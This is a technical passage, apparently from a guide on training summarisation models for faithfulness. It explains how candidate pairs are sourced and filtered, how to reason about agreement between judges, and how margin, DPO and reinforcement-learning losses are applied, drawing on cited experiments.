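A judge's reliability varies so much from pair to pair that the choice of pairs affects the training labels as much as the choice of judge does. A developer decides how to produce the candidates, and then which pairs to discard because their labels are doubtful or they would teach something other than faithfulness.

### Sources of candidates

The easiest candidates to produce come from the generator itself. How much they differ depends on the decoding method, the procedure that turns the generator's probabilities into text. Beam search can return the second most probable summary it finds as well as the first. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how often it draws unlikely ones. A token with raw score z gets a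 probability proportional to exp(z / τ). If "4" is 7.4 times as probable as "3" at temperature 1, it is only 1.5 times as probable at temperature 5, and wrong digits become common.

These methods produce summaries that differ widely in faithfulness. When Ye and colleagues used BART to summarise XSum articles, the first beam-search output had an average AlignScore of 61.9, the second beam-search output 61.5, the greedy output 58.9 and a random sample 19.2. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) also raised the sampling temperature. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. Beam search scored 89.2, sampling at temperature 1 scored 57.7, and sampling at temperature 5 scored 24.7.

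Candidates can also come from several models, which gives a wider range of errors and phrasing, but the models may differ in style. In one set of biomedical summaries, the model PRIMERA copied longer passages from the source than LongT5 did, and its summaries scored higher on an automatic measure of faithfulness (0.86 against 0.82). A generator trained on pairs that mix their summaries could learn to copy.

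The remaining option is to take a good summary and damage it. The developer then knows which version is worse without asking a judge.

| Candidates in the pair | Typical difference | What the pair can teach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two beam-search outputs | A few words | Small factual distinctions | The judge orders them wrongly |
| Beam search and greedy | A phrase or two | Small factual distinctions | A fixed preference for one method can ruin the generator |
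| Beam search and random sample | Most of the text | To avoid improbable text | The difference is too obvious to teach much |
| Outputs of two models | Style, length and copying, as well as facts | A wider range of errors | The generator learns one model's style |
| Good text and a corrupted copy | Known, inserted errors | To avoid those errors | The generator would never have made them |

A developer can avoid the last of these risks by collecting real errors. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses GPT-4o to mark unsupported passages in summaries written by a language model. Summaries with no marks become positive examples and the rest become negative ones. The labels therefore depend on how accurately GPT-4o marks the summaries.

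### How much to corrupt

Two experiments suggest that moderate corruption works best. In *TrueBrief*, a language model replaced names and other entities in a good summary with false ones, then rewrote some sentences to add unsupported information. The paper keeps the style of both versions similar, because otherwise the generator may learn the style of the preferred summary instead of its faithfulness. A generator with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.73 for faithfulness after imitation training alone. Preference training with only the false entities lowered the score to 0.71. Adding a light rewrite raised it to 0.77, but a heavy rewrite left it at 0.71. Preference training did not improve generators with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which scored 0.93 and 0.96 with or without it, but they had little room to improve.

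*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) produces errors by generating some tokens without access to the source. It trains a generator on half of the data, then creates a bad output for each remaining example, one token at a time. With probability 1 − α, the next token comes from the trained generator, which is given the source. With probability α, it comes from the original model, which is given only the text written so far. The resulting text is fluent but drifts away from the source. The preferred output is always the human-written reference.

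When α is low, the bad outputs are so close to the generator's normal writing that training makes both good and bad outputs less likely, and the generator starts repeating itself. The generator barely changes when α is high, because the bad outputs are too easy to recognise. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. On XSum, the method raised the AlignScore of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 56.3 to 65.1, but its ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference, fell from 34.9 to 27.6.

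Duong and colleagues also asked people to compare 125 descriptions of Wikipedia tables on faithfulness alone. The annotators preferred the new generator's description in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary generator's in 15.2%, and saw no difference in the rest. This is good evidence that training on synthetic errors can make real outputs more faithful. But the method assumes that the references are faithful, which is doubtful for XSum.

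### Errors the generator is likely to make

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the most systematic study of which examples to choose, *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* They used three datasets of long scientific texts: hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. For each training document, they prepared 66 candidate summaries. The six positives were the reference summary and five GPT-3 paraphrases of it. The 60 negatives were corrupted versions of the reference. They made some by swapping entities or numbers for others from the same document or elsewhere in the dataset, and the rest by deleting phrases and having a language model fill the gaps.

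Only four candidates fitted in the GPU's memory, so each training run used two positives and two negatives per document. Adams and colleagues varied only how they chose the four candidates. They trained PRIMERA to separate its internal representations of positives and negatives, and scored its new summaries by combining three automatic faithfulness measures. The scores are in standard deviations, with PRIMERA's score before this extra training set to 0.

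| How the four candidates were chosen | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: unlikely positives, likely negatives | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Least varied wording | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 |
| Smallest faithfulness gap | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Largest faithfulness gap | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
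| Easy: likely positives, unlikely negatives | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

"Likely" here means that PRIMERA gave the text a high probability before the extra training. The hard sets gave the best average, more than twice that of the easy sets. This makes sense because a corrupted summary to which the generator gives a high probability contains an error it might make, and training it to avoid an error it would never make changes little.

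However, the advantage comes mostly from chemistry. On the hospital records, hard and easy sets did equally well, and on the biomedical papers, random choice did slightly better than hard sets. The differences are also only fractions of a standard deviation. Adams and colleagues say they identify trends, not causes, because changing one property of a set usually changes others. For example, likely negatives may also copy more of the source.

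Four of the paper's own authors, all chemists, then checked the generated abstracts for 25 chemistry papers, which they saw in random order. They found an average of 1.90 errors per abstract from the generator trained on hard sets, compared with 3.24 from PRIMERA before the extra training. They also ranked three versions of each abstract by relevance, with 1 as the best. The average rank was 2.12 for abstracts generated after the extra training and 2.04 for those generated before it.

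Part of the drop in errors may come from shorter abstracts. In the one example printed in full, the new abstract is much shorter than the other two, and the annotator noted that this limited the number of errors. Across the trained models, longer summaries also scored as less faithful (a correlation of −0.75). Counting errors per sentence or per claim would have been fairer.

These results show which errors are worth training on, but they don't test a judge's rankings, because the positives and negatives were determined by how the pairs were built. Labeling pairs this way can be an advantage. On the hospital records, the intact references and every type of corrupted copy averaged 0.52 on the one measure designed to check facts. Ranking by that measure would have been close to useless there, while the constructed labels still identified the damaged version.

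### Always preferring beam search

Choi and colleagues found another way to build pairs without a judge. Beam search is more faithful on average than random sampling, so they made its output the preferred summary in every pair and a random sample the rejected one, then trained with DPO. On TL;DR, GPT-J's AlignScore rose from 89.2 to 91.6 and Mistral-7B's from 87.9 to 92.1, but Llama 2's rose by only 0.4 points.

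The rule works only when the gap between the two methods is large. When Choi and colleagues replaced the random sample with a greedy output, GPT-J's AlignScore fell to 52.0 and its ROUGE-L fell from 26.7 to 0.9, so its output had almost nothing in common with the reference summaries. They attributed this to the similarity of the two texts in each pair. Repeating the original procedure for several rounds made the summaries more faithful, but they also copied more and more from the source, probably because beam search already tends to copy.

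A small human check gives some support to the AlignScore results. Choi and colleagues chose 100 posts where AlignScore accepted one trained model's summary and rejected another's. People preferred the accepted summary in 69 cases. So AlignScore is informative, but it disagrees with people on almost a third of pairs even when it accepts only one of the two summaries.

### Near-identical pairs and two weak judges

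Ye and colleagues kept the similar pairs but stopped assuming that beam search always gave the better summary. They paired the first beam-search output with either the second or the greedy output, so that most of the wording was the same and style could not explain a preference. They then scored both summaries with two metrics that need little compute, the histogram version of SummaC and SBERTScore. SBERTScore matches each summary sentence to the most similar source sentence by their embeddings. They dropped the pair if the two metrics gave different summaries the higher score, and used the rest for DPO.

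In a sample of 1,000 pairs for each setting, the judges disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs. The table shows the share of pairs dropped and the AlignScore before and after training. The scores after training are for whichever of the two pair types worked better.

| Generator | XSum: dropped | XSum: before | XSum: after | TL;DR: dropped | TL;DR: before | TL;DR: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
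| BART (0.4B) | 28.6% | 61.9 | 86.6 | 29.8% | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 31.8% | 59.7 | 75.8 | 27.3% | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 37.3% | 86.1 | 88.7 | 31.4% | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | 34.7% | 82.5 | 83.2 | 28.9% | 89.1 | 90.9 |

BART gained 24.7 points on XSum and slightly overtook the untrained LLaMA model, which is more than seven times its size. The newer models gained much less. Ye and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model improved least because the judges scored only its final summary, not the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

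The experiment also helps explain the collapse that Choi and colleagues saw. With pairs of beam-search and greedy outputs, BART scored 36.3 when the beam-search output always won and 86.1 when the two judges chose the winner and had to agree. Similar pairs are therefore not harmful in themselves. A fixed rule probably lets the generator lower its loss by exaggerating whatever distinguishes beam search from greedy decoding, whether or not that has anything to do with the source. This no longer works when either method can win. Similar pairs were also more useful than dissimilar ones, since the two judges raised BART's score to only 72.0 when the second candidate was a random sample.

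Using two judges seems to have mattered more than dropping the pairs they disagreed on. Training on labels from one judge lowered the generator's AlignScore in 13 of 32 runs, while training on labels from both lowered it in none of the 16 runs, even without the filter. Adding the filter raised the score in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in 5, with a median change of less than one point. The large gains from filtering were all on XSum, with BART and GPT-J. On TL;DR, the filter slightly lowered both models' scores, perhaps because losing training pairs hurt more than cleaner labels helped.

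There was no human evaluation, so the size of the real improvement is uncertain. AlignScore was not used in training, but like SummaC it measures entailment between parts of the source and the summary, so the two metrics may have some of the same errors. A language model compared overall quality on 500 documents from each dataset and judged the older summaries better in seven of eight settings. The new summaries won between 39.0% and 51.4% of comparisons. The main reason the model gave was that the older summaries contained more detail, so the trained generators had apparently become more faithful partly by leaving details out.

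### The arithmetic of agreement

An agreement filter works better the less often the judges make the same mistake. Suppose two judges each order 70% of pairs correctly, their errors are independent, and there are no ties. They agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Both are right on 49% of all pairs, so 84% of the labels they agree on are correct (0.49 / 0.58). The filter discards 42% of the pairs and cuts the error rate from 30% to 16%.

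Now suppose the same two judges disagree on only 30% of pairs. Their errors must be correlated, because independent judges of this accuracy would disagree on 42%. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is right, so each judge is right on half of the disputed pairs. With a for the accuracy of each judge and d for the rate of disagreement, both are right on a − d/2 of all pairs, and the accuracy of the labels that remain is

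(a − d/2) / (1 − d) = (0.70 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 79%

Applied to 10,000 pairs, the numbers are:

| Labelling method | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 5,800 | 4,900 | 900 | 84% |
| Two judges that disagree on 30% | 7,000 | 5,500 | 1,500 | 79% |
| Two judges that never disagree | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |

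The judges used by Ye and colleagues disagreed on about 30% of pairs. If each judge were 70% accurate, between 78% and 82% of the labels they agreed on would be correct, depending on the setting. But two independent judges that are each 82% accurate would also disagree on about 30% of pairs, and 95% of the labels they agreed on would be correct. Because the disagreement rate is about the same in both cases, a developer needs human labels to tell them apart.

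Real judges make errors that are far from independent. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested three language models as judges on pairs of grammar-corrected sentences. They matched human preferences 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, about 98% of their unanimous labels would have been correct. The actual figure was 83.1%, less than three points above the best single judge.

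The judges' faithfulness labels matched the human preferences much less often. The best judge matched them 68.5% of the time, but unanimous labels did so only 56.1% of the time because the other two judges were below 50%. The human preferences in that dataset probably concern overall quality, so a correction that people liked less could still have been more faithful. In a smaller test where four annotators judged faithfulness directly, unanimous labels matched their consensus on 21 of 25 pairs. A developer should check how often each judge agrees with people on faithfulness itself, since adding a weak judge can make the labels worse.

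Adding more judges does not necessarily solve the problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's reactions to advertising in chatbot answers, five of eight language models agreed more with one another than with the other three. A majority vote of all eight was less accurate than one small judge trained on human preferences. A second judge is more useful if it works differently from the first, such as an entailment model used alongside a claim-splitting judge. Both may reward copying, however.

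In the grammar study, agreement filtering also removed many pairs that people found unclear. Annotators reached a consensus on 31 of 50 pairs that the judges had labelled unanimously, but on only 19 of 50 that had split the judges. The judges' label was right for 24 of those 31 pairs and 11 of those 19. Removing unclear pairs is useful, but the filter probably removes subtle errors too, and these may be the ones the generator most needs to learn from. A developer could restore some subtle errors by adding corrupted summaries to which the generator assigns a high probability, since the labels on these summaries don't depend on a judge.

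Discarding pairs has other drawbacks. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) trained general-purpose models only on answers that had passed several evaluators. This shortened training, but preparing the data took extra work and the models' answers became slightly less varied. The results for a Llama model were mixed.

### Setting a minimum score gap

A single judge can also filter pairs through a minimum score gap, chosen on the labelled sample. The invented validation results for 400 pairs, given earlier, show the effect of different minimums:

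| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | People agree with the judge | People see no difference | People prefer the other | Labels people share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 219 | 114 | 67 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 280 | 183 | 60 | 37 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 180 | 135 | 28 | 17 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 80 | 68 | 8 | 4 | 85% |

A minimum of 0.20 is sensible here, because raising it to 0.50 would discard another 100 pairs, including 67 on which people agree with the judge. If new candidates are easy to generate, the developer can set a higher minimum and generate more of them to replace the discarded pairs.

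In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) generated ten answers to each question and scored each answer by the share of its claims that web searches supported. This measures factuality, but the same selection method works for faithfulness. From the 45 possible pairs for each question, they kept the one with the largest gap in scores, provided that the gap was more than 0.1 and the answers were similar in length. About 4,000 questions yielded 3,700 pairs. A minimum of 0.1 is fairly low. In answers with 20 claims each, it amounts to two claims, so two mistakes by the judge could create the whole gap.

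Choosing the largest gap often works less well as the number of candidates grows. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated up to 200 answers to each prompt and paired the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. More answers often made the trained models worse. They then defined seven points in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

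The most effective choice of rejected answer was usually one about two standard deviations below the mean, not the very worst one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with an answer two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on a general chat benchmark, about 3 points better than the usual pairing of best and worst. Pairing answers one and two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of only 34.6%.

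The worst answers may be so bad that they teach the generator little. Another possible reason is that extreme scores are more likely to be mistakes. The lowest score out of 200 often belongs to an answer the judge has underrated, and the highest to one it has overrated. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the lowest-scored of five random answers and preferring the highest-scored of all the candidates. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected answer is less extreme than in their best setting, but it doesn't become more extreme as the number of candidates grows.

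These results seem to conflict with those of Adams and colleagues, who found that small faithfulness gaps worked slightly better on average than large ones. The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. A corrupted summary is worse than the original however close their scores are, so a small gap makes the pair harder without making its label less reliable. When the label comes from the judge's scores, a small gap also makes it doubtful. A minimum gap is therefore important for judge-labelled pairs but unnecessary for corrupted ones. The evidence from Xiao and colleagues concerns general chat quality, so the two-standard-deviation rule still needs testing on faithfulness.

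### Matching length

If the preferred candidate is usually shorter, the generator can learn to write less instead of avoiding errors. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO readily exploits differences in length. The generators in that study were trained on human preferences and became more verbose. Faithfulness rankings tend to favor shorter text. Chen and colleagues explain that removing unsupported statements shortens an answer, so the more factual candidate in a pair is often the shorter one.

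Their remedy was to keep a pair only if the lengths were within 10% of each other. With l₁ for the length of the preferred answer and l₂ for the length of the rejected one, the condition is

|1 − l₁ / l₂| ≤ 0.1

If the two answers in a pair may differ in length by up to 10%, a rejected answer of 200 words could be paired with a preferred one of 180 to 220 words. This still allows a consistent bias, since every preferred answer could be 10% shorter than the rejected one. A developer should therefore also compare the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers, and rebalance the pairs if one side is clearly longer. Answers of similar length can still differ in detail, because a vague summary can be as long as a specific one.

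### Filtering the flood-wall pairs

The four flood-wall candidates show how the filters work together. The table uses the illustrative scores from the entailment judge and the claim-splitting judge, with a minimum entailment gap of 0.25 and the 10% length rule. Candidate A has 6 words and the other three have 12 each.

| Pair | Do both judges prefer the same one? | Entailment gap | Lengths | Result |
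|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | No, the claim judge ties them | 0.03 | 6 and 12 | Dropped |
| A over C | Yes | 0.36 | 6 and 12 | Dropped |
| A over D | Yes | 0.58 | 6 and 12 | Dropped |
| B over C | Yes | 0.33 | 12 and 12 | Kept |
| B over D | Yes | 0.55 | 12 and 12 | Kept |
| C over D | No, the claim judge ties them | 0.22 | 12 and 12 | Dropped |

The agreement filter and the minimum gap both remove the two pairs with no real difference in faithfulness. Only the length rule removes "A over C" and "A over D", which are labeled correctly, but training on them would reward leaving out details. Of the two pairs that remain, "B over D" has the larger gap, so a rule that keeps one pair per document would normally select it. "B over C" is the better training example because its candidates differ only in the wrong digit.

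## Training the generator on the ranking

Training on the remaining pairs adjusts the generator to minimize a formula called a loss. A margin loss penalizes the generator unless the better candidate is more probable than the worse one by a set amount. DPO measures how much the gap in probability between the two has changed from that in a frozen copy of the starting model. Reinforcement learning doesn't require pairs, because it uses the judge's score for each new output as the reward.

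### Margin losses

Take a document x with a preferred candidate y⁺ and a rejected candidate y⁻. Let g be the gap between their log-probabilities under the current generator:

g = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

The gap is positive when the generator has the pair in the right order. The pairwise margin loss is

L = max(0, δ − g)

where δ, the margin, is a positive number that the developer chooses. Once g reaches δ, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. Until then, every increase in g lowers the loss by the same amount.

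Candidates B and C from the flood-wall story are identical up to the last digit, so the probabilities of the shared words cancel and g depends only on that digit (assuming the text is equally likely to end after either one). Suppose that after "by 7 votes to" the generator assigns "3" a probability of 0.50, "4" a probability of 0.30, and everything else 0.20. Then g = log 0.30 − log 0.50 = −0.51, and with δ = 1 the loss is 1.51.

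Training changes the generator's parameters, but the effect is easiest to follow in the raw scores of the two digits, whose difference equals g. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step adds 0.1 to the score of "4" and subtracts 0.1 from the score of "3". The gap rises to −0.31 and the loss falls to 1.31. The probability of "4" is now 0.34 and the probability of "3" is 0.46. After three such steps "4" scores higher than "3", and after eight the pair stops contributing to the loss. A real model uses the same parameters for every document, so the step also changes how it writes numbers elsewhere, which is the purpose of the training.

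The list version handles all the candidates for a document at once. With the candidates numbered from best to worst, it is

L = Σ max(0, δ(j − i) − log P(yᵢ | x) + log P(yⱼ | x)), summed over all i < j

BRIO uses a second version of the loss, in which the required gap grows with the distance between two candidates in the ranking. A third version makes the gap proportional to the difference in the judge's scores, δ(sᵢ − sⱼ). The table shows the gaps each version requires between the flood-wall candidates, using the entailment judge's scores, with δ = 1 for the first two versions and δ = 3 for the third.

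| Pair | Judge's score gap | Pairwise margin | List margin | Score-gap margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C over D | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| B over C | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| A over C | 0.36 | 1 | 2 | 1.08 |
| B over D | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 1.65 |
| A over D | 0.58 | 1 | 3 | 1.74 |

Although A and B are equally faithful, the pairwise and list versions require as large a gap between them as between B and C. The score-gap version requires almost no gap between A and B, but it relies on the judge's scores being meaningful.

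Zhao and colleagues compared the three losses on four summarisation datasets. The pairwise loss improved the average ROUGE score by 4.3% over imitation training, the score-gap loss by 3.6% and the list loss by 3.5%. They concluded that the order of candidates matters more than their exact scores. But the differences are small, and the experiment scored candidates by their similarity to the reference, so the result may not hold for a faithfulness judge that produces many near-ties.

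### Keeping the generator close to its starting point

A margin loss depends only on the difference between two log probabilities, not on how high they are. If the probabilities of B and C fall from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.001, the difference between their natural logs grows from 1.1 to 2.3. The loss improves, but the generator has become less likely to produce either text. The lost probability goes to other texts, which no judge has checked.

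Developers therefore add a regularising term:

L_total = L + λ L_reg

Here λ sets the strength of the term. One choice for L_reg is the ordinary imitation loss on the reference summary. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

L_reg = Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | ȳ₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎, x) log [P(v | ȳ₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎, x) / P₀(v | ȳ₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎, x)]

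Here ȳ is the reference, t runs over its positions, v runs over the vocabulary, and P₀ is the starting model. Zhao and colleagues found that the two choices worked equally well. About 85% of the improvement remained without either, so the term is mainly a safeguard.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO builds the anchor into the loss itself. Let g₀ be the log-probability gap of the same pair under the frozen starting model. The DPO loss is

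L = −log σ(h), where h = β(g − g₀) and σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant, often about 0.1. The quantity h, sometimes called the reward margin, is positive when training has widened the gap in favour of the preferred candidate. The loss falls as h grows but never reaches zero.

For B and C, g₀ = −0.51. Before the first step, g equals g₀, so h = 0 and the loss is log 2 = 0.6931, as it is for every pair. The strength of the update is β(1 − σ(h)), which is 0.05 when β is 0.1. With the same learning rate as before, the raw score of "4" rises by 0.005 and the raw score of "3" falls by 0.005. The gap moves from −0.51 to −0.50, and the loss falls to 0.6926. This small move is not a weakness, because a learning rate twenty times higher would reproduce the margin loss's first step.

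The margin loss pushes at full strength until B is more probable than C by a fixed amount. DPO rewards any increase in B's probability relative to C's, whatever the starting point, and its push weakens gradually. The DPO loss can therefore be low for a pair even when the generator still gives C a higher probability than B.

With only one label per pair, DPO also has no finite target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* derives the ideal result if DPO knew the share α of raters who prefer y⁺:

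P*(y⁺ | x) / P*(y⁻ | x) = [P₀(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

A single verdict from a judge amounts to α = 1, which makes the ideal ratio infinite. In practice, the length of training and the learning rate determine how far the generator moves.

### Reinforcement learning on the score

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a new output y, the judge gives it a score s(x, y), and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is the average of

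s(x, y) − β [log P(y | x) − log P₀(y | x)]

over the outputs that the generator writes. The ideal solution multiplies the starting ratio of any two outputs by exp((s₁ − s₂) / β). With β = 0.1, the ratio of B to C would rise by a factor of e^3.3, from 0.6 to about 16, while the ratio of A to B would change by a factor of only 1.35. Reinforcement learning therefore retains the size of the judge's score differences, including any that are meaningless.

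Zhao and colleagues also tested a related offline method, which maximises the probability-weighted average score of a fixed set of candidates. For B and C that average is 0.375 × 0.95 + 0.625 × 0.62 = 0.74, and it would rise to 0.95 if the generator moved all the weight to B. This loss improved ROUGE by 3.5%, about as much as the list loss.

### What each method keeps and costs

| Method | What it keeps of the judge's score | Cost | Stability |
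|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise margin | The order | Two candidates in memory, all judging done beforehand | Stops at the margin, but needs an anchor |
| List margin | The ranks | Every candidate in memory | As above |
| Score-gap margin | The size of the differences | Same as pairwise | Passes on noise in the scores |
| DPO | The order | Also needs the frozen model's probabilities | Never stops pushing, and both probabilities can fall |
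| Reinforcement learning | The whole score | New outputs and new judgements throughout | Most variable, and sensitive to the judge's errors on new outputs |

Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, chose a margin loss partly because DPO has to run two models, the one being trained and a frozen one. If the set of pairs is fixed, the developer can calculate the frozen model's probabilities once before training, and then run only the model being trained.

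Reinforcement learning costs more because new outputs must be judged throughout training. SLiC-NLI, the method of Zablotskaia and colleagues, used 50,000 training steps with batches of 128 examples. Judging one new summary for each of those examples in a reinforcement-learning run would take 6.4 million judgements. At the prices given earlier, they would cost about $530 with FaithLens and $82,000 with GPT-5.2, though many runs are shorter. In return, the training always targets errors the current generator makes, whereas a fixed set of candidates becomes outdated as the generator changes. A developer can get part of that advantage by alternating between training on pairs and generating new candidates.

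A theoretical result suggests that losing the score differences does little harm. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a reward that ranks all outputs correctly is enough to improve on the starting model, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. No actual judge orders every pair correctly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement with any particular judge.

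The pairwise margin loss with a KL term is a sensible method to try first. It takes little compute, its margin term drops to zero once the generator scores the more faithful output higher by the set margin, and it has the most direct evidence from human evaluations of faithfulness.

### SLiC-NLI on five datasets

That evidence comes from Zablotskaia and colleagues. Their judge was T5-11B, trained on a difficult entailment dataset, and their generator was T5 Large, with 500 million parameters (770 million according to the paper's appendix). They trained the generator on its own ranked candidates with the pairwise margin loss and a KL term. Training took between five hours and seven days, depending on the dataset.

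The five datasets were XSum and CNN/DailyMail (news), ForumSum (internet forum discussions), SAMSum (chat conversations) and RedditTIFU (personal stories). For the human evaluation, three crowd workers checked each of 100 summaries per dataset and system, and a majority vote determined whether the summary counted as fully supported by the document. In the table, "after" means after training on the ranking, and "with length term" means a variant that also discourages changes in length.

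| Dataset | Judge: before | Judge: after | Judge: with length term | People: before | People: after | People: with length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 48.5% | 80.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 85% | 82% |
| SAMSum | 73.0% | 86.6% | 84.6% | 88% | 93% | 91% |
| RedditTIFU | 69.1% | 85.8% | 80.9% | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| ForumSum | 73.0% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 92.6% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

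The 18-point gain on XSum is well beyond the sampling error for 100 summaries. The trained generator also did better than two other systems designed for faithfulness. People accepted 76% of the summaries from FROST, which plans the names and numbers in a summary and drops unsupported ones, and 69% of those from CLIFF, which uses contrastive training.

The other four datasets provide much weaker evidence. Human judgements changed by between −3 and +5 points, too little to distinguish from no change with samples of 100. On ForumSum, people accepted slightly fewer summaries after training without the length term, although Zablotskaia and colleagues write that the method consistently improved factuality. People had accepted at least 88% of the original summaries on these four datasets, so there was less room for improvement than on XSum. The judge was stricter than the crowd workers, and its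 score rose far more than theirs on RedditTIFU and SAMSum.

On CNN/DailyMail, even the judge's score barely changed after training. Summaries in that dataset mostly copy from the article, so nearly all of the candidates for a document received similar, high entailment scores, and a generator can learn little from a ranking of near-equal candidates. The other four datasets had a good mixture of high-scoring and low-scoring candidates. A developer can check for similar scores before training by plotting them.

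### Longer and more repetitive summaries

Training on the entailment ranking also made the summaries longer and more repetitive. Repetition here is the percentage of repeated tokens in a summary.

| Dataset | Length: before | Length: after | Length: with length term | Repetition: before | Repetition: after | Repetition: with length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 17.8 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
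| SAMSum | 18.6 | 30.0 | 20.6 | 2.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| RedditTIFU | 14.5 | 18.9 | 15.4 | 0.7% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| ForumSum | 31.7 | 38.1 | 30.6 | 7.9% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 51.1 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 2.7% | 15.7% | 6.1% |

The entailment scores had a slight positive correlation with length, and repeating a supported sentence adds length without adding an error. The entailment ranking was probably the main cause of the repetition on CNN/DailyMail, where the same kind of training with similarity to the reference left repetition at only 3.8%. On ForumSum, training on similarity had already raised repetition to 14.0%, so the entailment ranking cannot be the only cause there.

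The length term compares a candidate's length l(y) with the length of the reference l(ȳ):

f(y) = 1 − |1 − l(y) / l(ȳ)|

A candidate of the same length as the reference has f = 1, and one that is half as long or 50% longer has f = 0.5. The factor multiplies each log-probability in the margin loss, with a constant α that sets its overall strength:

L = max(0, δ − α f(y⁺) log P(y⁺ | x) + α f(y⁻) log P(y⁻ | x))

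The formula changes how strongly each candidate influences training. If the preferred summary is 50% longer than the reference, training raises its probability half as strongly as it would for a summary of the right length. At twice the reference length, f is zero. Beyond that, f is negative, so training would lower the probability of a preferred summary. The formula also weakens the push against rejected summaries of the wrong length, and it no longer enforces the judge's order exactly.

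On SAMSum the term removed most of the extra length and all of the extra repetition, but lowered the judge's score by two points. On CNN/DailyMail it removed only about a fifth of the extra length. On XSum it lowered the average quality rating from 3.43 to 3.21 out of 5, still above the original generator's 2.96. On SAMSum the quality rating rose from 3.41 to 3.94 without the term but only to 3.54 with it, so some of the apparent gain in quality there may have come from longer, more detailed summaries.

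### A ranking that the probabilities barely learned

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* directly measured how well a generator's probabilities follow the judge's ranking after training. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on news, how-to articles and everyday conversations. Each document had 15 candidate summaries, 14 from a collection of summaries by various models and one from the model being trained. The judge was FineSurE, but the main experiments used only its scores for completeness (how many key facts the summary includes) and conciseness (how many of the summary's sentences contain a key fact), not faithfulness.

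The training used the list margin loss with the average log-probability per token. Two further terms raised the scores of the model's new summaries and let users choose between completeness and conciseness. The table shows the median within-document rank correlation between a summary's probability and its judge score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Before | After | Middle half of documents, after |
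|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | −0.02 | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 |
| Mistral | −0.03 | 0.09 | −0.19 to 0.38 |

These are small gains for a method designed to align the two orders. The paper also reports a median Kendall's tau of 0.11 for the trained LLaMA. Assuming no ties, the model ordered about 56% of pairs as the judge did, compared with 51% before training. For more than a quarter of documents, the trained LLaMA's order still correlated negatively with the judge's.

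The margin loss on its own raised LLaMA's correlation only to 0.07. The resulting model repeated itself so often that Liu and colleagues left it out of their quality comparison. The repetition is more likely to have come from the candidates than from the lack of a KL or imitation term, since Zhao and colleagues kept most of their improvement without one. Most of the candidates came from other models, so raising their probability probably pulled the generator towards text it would not normally write.

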